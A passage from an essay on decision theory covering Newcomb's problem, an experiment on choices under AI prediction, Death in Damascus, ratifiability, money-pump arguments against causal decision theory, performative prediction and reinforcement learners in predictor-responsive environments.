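CDT earns more only if Δ is below x/z = 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. If setting the theory fully determined the prediction, Δ would be 1 and EDT would earn $999,000 more per person. If setting the theory had no effect on the prediction, Δ would be 0 and CDT would earn $1,000 more per person.

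The same threshold appears in EDT's calculation. EDT recommends taking one box if the probability of a two-box prediction is more than 0.001 higher among people who take both boxes than among people who take one. This statistical difference can differ from Δ, which is a causal effect. The predictor that relies on where people grew up predicts two boxes for 70% of those who take both and 30% of those who take one, a difference of 0.4. But teaching everyone a new decision theory would not change where they grew up, so Δ is 0. People would average $500,000 if everyone followed EDT and $501,000 if everyone followed CDT.

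A predictor that studied people's eye movements or brain activity might detect the change, and even slight sensitivity to it would favour EDT. Which theory a population should follow therefore depends on how the predictor works as well as how often it is right, but the usual statement of the problem gives only the predictor's accuracy.

Sjölander again assumes that people's models are correct, and also that two theories with the same advice lead to the same predictions. He also considers theories under which people choose at random. Suppose people who take both boxes with probability p are predicted to do so with probability p². The best p is then 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

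### What people do when an AI predicts them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a small version of the problem for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI system had predicted their choice and that Box B's contents could no longer change. They learned nothing about the system's accuracy. In control groups, a random device determined the contents. Across four preregistered online studies there were 1,305 participants:

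| Study | Participants | Took one box with AI prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| 2 | 601 | 45% without a prior chat, 42% with one | 15.3% with a random generator |
| 3, imagined situations | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's |
| 4, five rounds | 201 | 30.6% in the last round if the AI always predicted both | No control group |

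In one imagined situation, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether the participant would interview elsewhere. Declining another interview corresponded to taking one box. Across the first two studies combined, AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

No algorithm predicted the participants' choices. In the first study, for example, the program put $3 in Box B for every participant in the AI group. In Sjölander's terms, Δ was zero, so leaving Box A behind cost a participant a dollar. Naito and Shirado estimate that this reduced earnings by 10.7% if Box B was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty.

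Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but participants' stated beliefs only partly fit that interpretation. With these payoffs, the evidential formula favours one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. Participants in the AI groups of the second study estimated it at about 62% on average, which makes one box worth 3 × 0.62 = $1.86 and both boxes worth 1 + 3 × 0.38 = $2.14. Those who took one box also did not give clearly higher estimates than those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they expect their actual choice to match the one they had anticipated making, which could explain why similar estimates led to different choices.

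Some participants may also have misunderstood the task or doubted that the box's contents were fixed. Between 15% and 26% gave up the guaranteed dollar even when a random device filled the box, although all had passed a comprehension check. Confusion alone would not explain why the share was so much higher with an AI predictor, but it makes it hard to estimate how many participants reasoned evidentially.

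In the fourth study, participants saw the prediction and the result after each round. When the AI always predicted one box, the share of participants taking one box stayed about the same. When it always predicted both, that share fell, so the predictions became more accurate even though the program never changed. In the last round, 30.6% still took only the empty box, about twice the share in the second study's random groups. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons in the first two studies, because it compares different studies and the random groups had made only one choice.

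## Choices that change the agent's estimate of their own value

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) thinks that taking both boxes is better by $1,000, even as she grows more confident that she will take both. In some other problems, starting to lean towards one act gives the agent evidence that a different act would be better. If she then leans towards that act, the evidence changes again.

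### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes the version of this story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Weeks ago, Death predicted where the man would be and wrote the name of that city in his appointment book. The man knows this, and he will survive only if he is in the city Death did not write down.

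Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time for either city, survival is worth 100, and the journey to Aleppo costs 10. Let x be the probability that the man gives to going to Aleppo, assuming that he can have such a probability while he is still deciding. Then

P(Death waits in Aleppo) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

and by the causal formula

Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 10 = 80 − 80x

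Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

If he is nearly sure that he will stay, Aleppo looks far better, and if he is nearly sure that he will go, Damascus does. Both are worth 45 at x = 0.4375.

EDT does not have this problem. Whichever city the man chooses, he has a 10% chance of surviving, so Damascus is worth 10 and Aleppo, after the journey, is worth 0. He should therefore stay. CDT's recommendation would also be stable if Death were a worse predictor. If Death's accuracy were below 55%, a man who was sure he would stay would have too little to gain from leaving to justify the trip.

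### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for choices of this kind in the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes this as an equilibrium concept for a single agent. To apply the test, the man supposes that he has decided on a city, updates his beliefs about where Death is, and then compares the two cities again:

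| Supposing he has decided on | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 90 |
| Damascus | 80 | 10 |

Deciding to go to either city makes the other look better, so neither choice is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

The man might do better by tossing a biased coin. Suppose the coin sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.4375, and Death can foresee its bias but not how it will land. If Death then goes to Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.45, both cities are worth 45 to the man, and he has no reason to go against the result. Armendt notes that an even mixture is ratifiable in the original story, where the journey carries no penalty. But he also mentions Paul Weirich's variant, in which Death would know that the man had randomised and would hunt him down wherever he was. A rule that permits only ratifiable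 choices would then permit none, although the man must still choose.

### Deliberating towards an equilibrium

The man might instead deliberate like the smoker in Skyrms's model, leaning further towards whichever act looks better and recalculating as he goes. Suppose that x moves by one percentage point for each unit of difference in value, and that he starts out 10% likely to go:

| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
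|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 28.8 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 32% | 54.7 | 35.3 |
| 4 | 51% | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 39% | 48.5 | 41.5 |
| 6 | 46% | 42.9 | 47.1 |

He changes his mind at every step, but each swing is 60% as large as the one before, so x approaches 43.75%. If he moved by half a point per unit, x would approach that figure from one side. If he moved by more than 1.25 points per unit, the swings would grow. Armendt says that continuous deliberation of this kind always reaches the equilibrium in Death in Damascus, while deliberation in separate steps may need damping.

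Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012 and 2018) build on this model. Joyce argues that the man must keep deliberating because he should use all the evidence he can easily get about what his acts would cause, including his own leaning. Armendt thinks that CDT needs no addition. In his view, CDT ranks the acts by the man's beliefs at each moment, and a separate principle is needed for when he should stop thinking and act.

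At the equilibrium, the two cities have equal expected utility under CDT, so something other than further reasoning has to settle where the man goes. Armendt thinks he just picks one, as people do with any tie. Schwarz is not sure what the man should do, and observes that Skyrms sometimes treats indecision as merely a set of probabilities about one's own acts, which doesn't explain how an undecided person comes to act.

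The man's chance of survival depends on whether Death can foresee how he breaks the tie. If Death can't, the man survives about half the time. But in the story Death predicts where people end up, and if he is right about this man 90% of the time too, the man's chance of survival is 10%. People who deliberate until they reach the equilibrium and then pick in those proportions would average 10 − 0.4375 × 10, or about 5.6, although both cities had seemed to be worth 45.

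*Death in Damascus*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection based on this gap that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce. The objection adds a ticket to the story without travel costs. The man can buy it for $1 as part of his choice, and it pays $11 if he survives. At the equilibrium he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, so he values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. But if Death is hardly ever wrong, the man will almost certainly die, so the ticket is almost worthless.

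### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan offered counterexamples of this kind to CDT. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly confident that he is not a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Let pressing be worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. Suppose that 91% of people who press are psychopaths and 1% of people who don't. If y is the probability he gives to pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.9y, and pressing is worth

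10 − 100 × (0.01 + 0.9y) = 9 − 90y

Under the causal formula, someone who is sure that he won't press should press, because he has only a 1% chance of dying if he does. Egan finds this advice irrational, and most people seem to agree. Under the evidential formula, pressing is worth −81.

Armendt replies to Egan's parallel example, in which Mary wants to shoot her rival, but a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder also makes them miss. At first Mary thinks she would hit, so CDT favours shooting. Once she prefers shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT favours refraining. Armendt says that Egan judges CDT by the option it favoured under Mary's earlier beliefs, even though those beliefs have changed. The same reply applies to Paul, because CDT favours not pressing as soon as he is more than 10% likely to press.

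The reply shows that CDT doesn't simply recommend pressing. But it doesn't support the intuition that pressing is wrong, since at y = 10% pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, and CDT permits either. Whether that is acceptable depends on what breaks the tie. If it is something unrelated to psychopathy, such as which hand is nearer the button, then Paul learns nothing new from pressing. His chance of dying is 10%, and the gamble is fair. If psychopaths tend to break ties by pressing, then pressing will almost certainly kill him. Egan's description suggests the second reading, because it connects psychopathy with pressing itself and not with a particular way of deciding.

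### Paying for a coin toss

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant to the Damascus story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the argument in detail. Here travel is free, survival is worth 100 and the fee is 1. If p is the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, the causal formula gives

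Aleppo: 100(1 − p)

Damascus: 100p

Coin: 50 − 1 = 49

The values of the two cities add up to 100, so at least one of them is always worth 50 or more, and CDT never recommends paying for the coin toss. Yet if Death is right 90% of the time, half of the people who pay for the toss survive, while only 10% of those who choose for themselves survive. EDT values the toss at 49 and each city at 10. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

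Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that the man can't settle on either city, because each stops looking best once he leans towards it. His deliberation can end only when he is exactly undecided between the cities and certain he won't toss the coin. Some mechanism outside deliberation must then break the tie. If Death can't predict that mechanism, it serves as a free coin and the man would be foolish to pay for another, but if Death can predict it, it is useless to him.

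Lu thinks we need an explanation of how Death can foresee human choices but not a coin toss, and argues that once we have one, Ahmed's intuition in favour of paying loses its force. But one fairly ordinary explanation is that people's choices follow habits that others can learn, whereas a fair coin has no habits. Programs that play rock-paper-scissors rely on this, and a person who repeatedly lost to one would have good reason to pay for a die. I find Ahmed's intuition hard to give up in that setting, whatever we conclude about Death.

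### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

A box that he buys has money in it only 25% of the time, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. He could lose nothing by walking away, as EDT advises. But a follower of CDT buys:

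1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second.
2. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁.
3. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more.
4. By the causal formula, that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't stop him from buying, because when he is evenly divided between the boxes, he still expects to gain $0.50 from buying either one.

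The seller doesn't need to be especially good at predicting the buyer's choice. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put in $2.10. The buyer would value a box at 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 or more, and lose about $0.05 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept it by refusing both offers. CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, but there the prediction is made in between and ends the agent's influence over the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer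 point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* outlines a more general scheme for any case where the causal and evidential formulas give different expectations. At his equilibrium, the man in Damascus puts his chance of survival at 45% or 55%, depending on the city, so he would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he survives. As soon as he has chosen, he puts that chance at 10% and will sell the ticket back for 15 cents, losing 25 cents whether or not he survives. If he had foreseen the second offer, he might have refused the first. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer before the sale. Their buyer also knows all the rules from the start.

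They consider several defences of CDT. The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, which would gain him $0.50 on average, but CDT permits this without requiring it. The seller could also empty the boxes if she saw a coin. CDT would then advise against tossing, and the original argument would apply again. Ratifiability doesn't help a buyer without a coin, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he is sure to buy nothing, for instance, both boxes are probably full, so he would expect to do better by buying one. A buyer who follows a version of CDT that chooses a whole plan in advance refuses to pay on Monday, but he still buys a box when there is only Tuesday's offer.

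The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He might instead consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then buy neither box, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he would turn down each of two complementary bets, even though at least one of them must look favourable on any single distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems right for agents that others can predict and that can't randomise in secret. A causal decision theorist can still say that the buyer chose well given what he believed when he paid, but this defence is weak because he knew beforehand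 that he would soon think otherwise.

### Forecasts that people react to

The man has difficulty because he reacts to his own forecast of what he will do. Public forecasters face the same problem when their audience reacts. A pollster who predicts a landslide may keep the predicted winner's supporters at home, and a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. One might conclude that nobody can correctly forecast the behaviour of people who hear the forecast.

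In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this doesn't follow. Let f(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets if the pollster publishes the forecast p. A correct forecast is one for which f(p) = p. The argument that one exists is short:

1. A share of the vote is never below 0, so f(p) − p is zero or more when p is 0.
2. It is never above 1, so f(p) − p is zero or less when p is 1.
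3. If f is continuous, f(p) − p can't pass from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere.
4. At that point f(p) = p, and the forecast is correct.

A more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, does the same work for several quantities at once.

Suppose a candidate has 60% support, and that for each percentage point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, 0.4% of the electorate switch to the underdog. If the pollster publishes a forecast p, the candidate's vote share is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.4(p − 0.5) = 0.8 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60% would be correct if kept private, but publishing it reduces the candidate's share to 56%. The correct public forecast is about 57.1%, because publishing it produces that same share. To find it, the pollster must know how voters react to forecasts.

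There may also be more than one correct forecast. If 5% of depositors withdraw their savings when they expect 5% to do so, and 95% when they expect 95%, a forecast of either figure can be correct. The choice of forecast then helps determine whether the bank survives.

The argument fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. If the radio forecasts that at least half of them will use the bridge, they all use the tunnel to avoid the traffic, and otherwise they all use the bridge, so no forecast is correct. The reaction jumps because all the drivers switch to the tunnel at the same forecast. If their switching points were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a share 1 − p of them would use the bridge after a forecast of p, so a forecast of one half would be correct.

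A man in Damascus who always chooses whichever city looks better is like the drivers with a single threshold. If he thinks his probability of going to Aleppo is below 43.75%, he certainly goes, and if he thinks it is above that, he certainly stays, so no probability he could assign to going is correct. If he instead uses a coin that sends him to Aleppo with probability 43.75%, he can assign that probability correctly, so the coin is a ratifiable option even though neither city is.

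### Retraining on data that the forecast has changed

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast might publish one, see what happens, and revise it. Companies do something like this when they retrain statistical models on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this works, and calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

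They distinguish two aims. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself produce. Their example of a biased coin, with numbers added and turned into loans, shows the difference. Suppose that a group of applicants defaults at a rate of 74% when the bank forecasts 70%, and that each further point in the forecast raises the rate by 0.2 points:

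| Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 75% is stable, but the exaggerated forecast has the lowest error because it pushes applicants towards an outcome that is easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore cause more defaults. Picking the forecast with the lowest error resembles choosing between decision rules while accounting for how others respond, whereas stability is closer to ratifiability.

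Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far their distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distances shrink towards zero, so retraining converges when people react mildly enough and the error rises sharply enough around the best model.

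For the pollster, who minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. If the pollster publishes each election's result as the next forecast, and opinion is otherwise the same each time, a reaction of 0.4 gives forecasts of 60%, 56%, 57.6%, 57.0% and so on, approaching 57.1%. A reaction of 1.2 gives 60%, 48%, 62.4%, 45.1% and so on, with the swings growing each time, even though a forecast of about 54.5% would be correct. A pollster who published the average of the last forecast and the last result would converge even with this stronger reaction, as the man in Damascus does when he changes his mind in small steps.

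Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's three conditions is missing. In the drivers example, it alternates forever between forecasts of everyone and no one. Under a further condition on how the error responds to the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one. They tried the method on loan data, but they chose the formula for how applicants would react, so the simulation doesn't show how sensitive real borrowers are.

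*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives the same condition for convergence and no guarantee without it. Other researchers have extended the result to neural networks and to several forecasters. The original theorem requires a model's error to be convex in its parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and a neural network's error usually isn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes this requirement by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This is also more realistic, since few borrowers have seen a bank's parameters. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) draws on a convergence theorem for several forecasters who influence one another's data. With one forecaster, the theorem's conditions reduce to those of Perdomo and colleagues.

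### Learners whose surroundings react to their policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a program learns by trial and error while others respond to its policy. Its example is a self-driving car. If the car chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers couldn't tell which it had chosen, careful driving might work better. But if people learn that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than it was when the car chose at random.

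Value-based learners, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, increasingly favour the act with the highest estimated reward. If such a learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate when its policy settles down, and it chooses the best-looking act in the limit, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which no other act earns more than those it chooses. If another act did earn more, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from the policy.

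In Newcomb's problem, a learner that shifts towards whichever action earns more on average ends up with the lower payoff. In this version, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not what the learner will do on a given occasion, and it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with a probability equal to the policy's chance of taking one box. If the learner takes one box 90% of the time, taking one box earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $901,000, so the learner shifts towards taking both. The opaque box is then full less often, but taking both still earns $1,000 more, so the learner keeps shifting until it always takes both and earns $1,000 each time. A policy of always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000 each time.

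Bell and colleagues prove, with a relative of Brouwer's theorem, that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. A learner may still fail to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, travel carries no penalty and Death goes to each city as often as the policy does, so the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner, the ε-greedy learner, almost always takes the act that looks best and occasionally tries the others. If it goes to its preferred city 90% of the time, it survives on 10% of its visits there and 90% of its visits to the other city. It learns this, switches, and then has to switch again for the same reason. Over many trials it may visit both cities equally often, but it survives only 18% of the time, compared with 50% under the ratifiable policy, and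 its survival rate falls further if it experiments less.

A softmax learner chooses each act with a probability that increases smoothly with its estimated reward, so it can approach a mixture. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which it almost never settles. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is an even mixture. Near that mixture, an act earns more the more often the learner chooses it, so any small imbalance grows. Taking smaller steps, which worked for the pollster, doesn't help this learner settle.

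In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some value-based learners do find the optimal policy of playing each move with equal probability. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to react only partly to a policy. A learner that stops experimenting can settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable in the full sense. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner that always takes one box never finds out that taking both would add $1,000, and it earns more than it would if it had found out.

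These learners have no built-in decision theory, but in these problems they behave much as CDT advises because they compare acts while the policy, and with it the prediction, stays roughly the same. Their choices depend on which events the rewards in their records correlate with. If the predictor foresees the act itself with 99% accuracy, instead of only the policy, taking one box has the higher average reward in those records, as in the evidential calculation, so a value-based learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) similarly found that simple learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma chose the act with the highest expected utility, and suggested techniques from CDT for cases where that is undesirable. The same algorithm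 can therefore appear to follow CDT in one setting and EDT in another, so predicting its choices from its code also requires knowing whether the predictor foresees the act or only the policy.

The source of the rewards also affects what an agent learns to choose. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, where the overseer calculates the expected utility of what the agent did. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. For instance, an overseer who has not seen inside the boxes and uses the evidential formula would score taking one box higher, so an agent that learns from those scores would take one box. If the overseer used the causal formula, the agent would learn to take both.

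Engineers who want the best policy in such environments may have to compare policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to do so. It describes an agent for small, single-state problems, including Newcomb-like ones, that plans for the lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments. This is close to the repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested for the buyer of boxes, but this agent evaluates its whole policy, so it can account for how the environment would respond to that policy.
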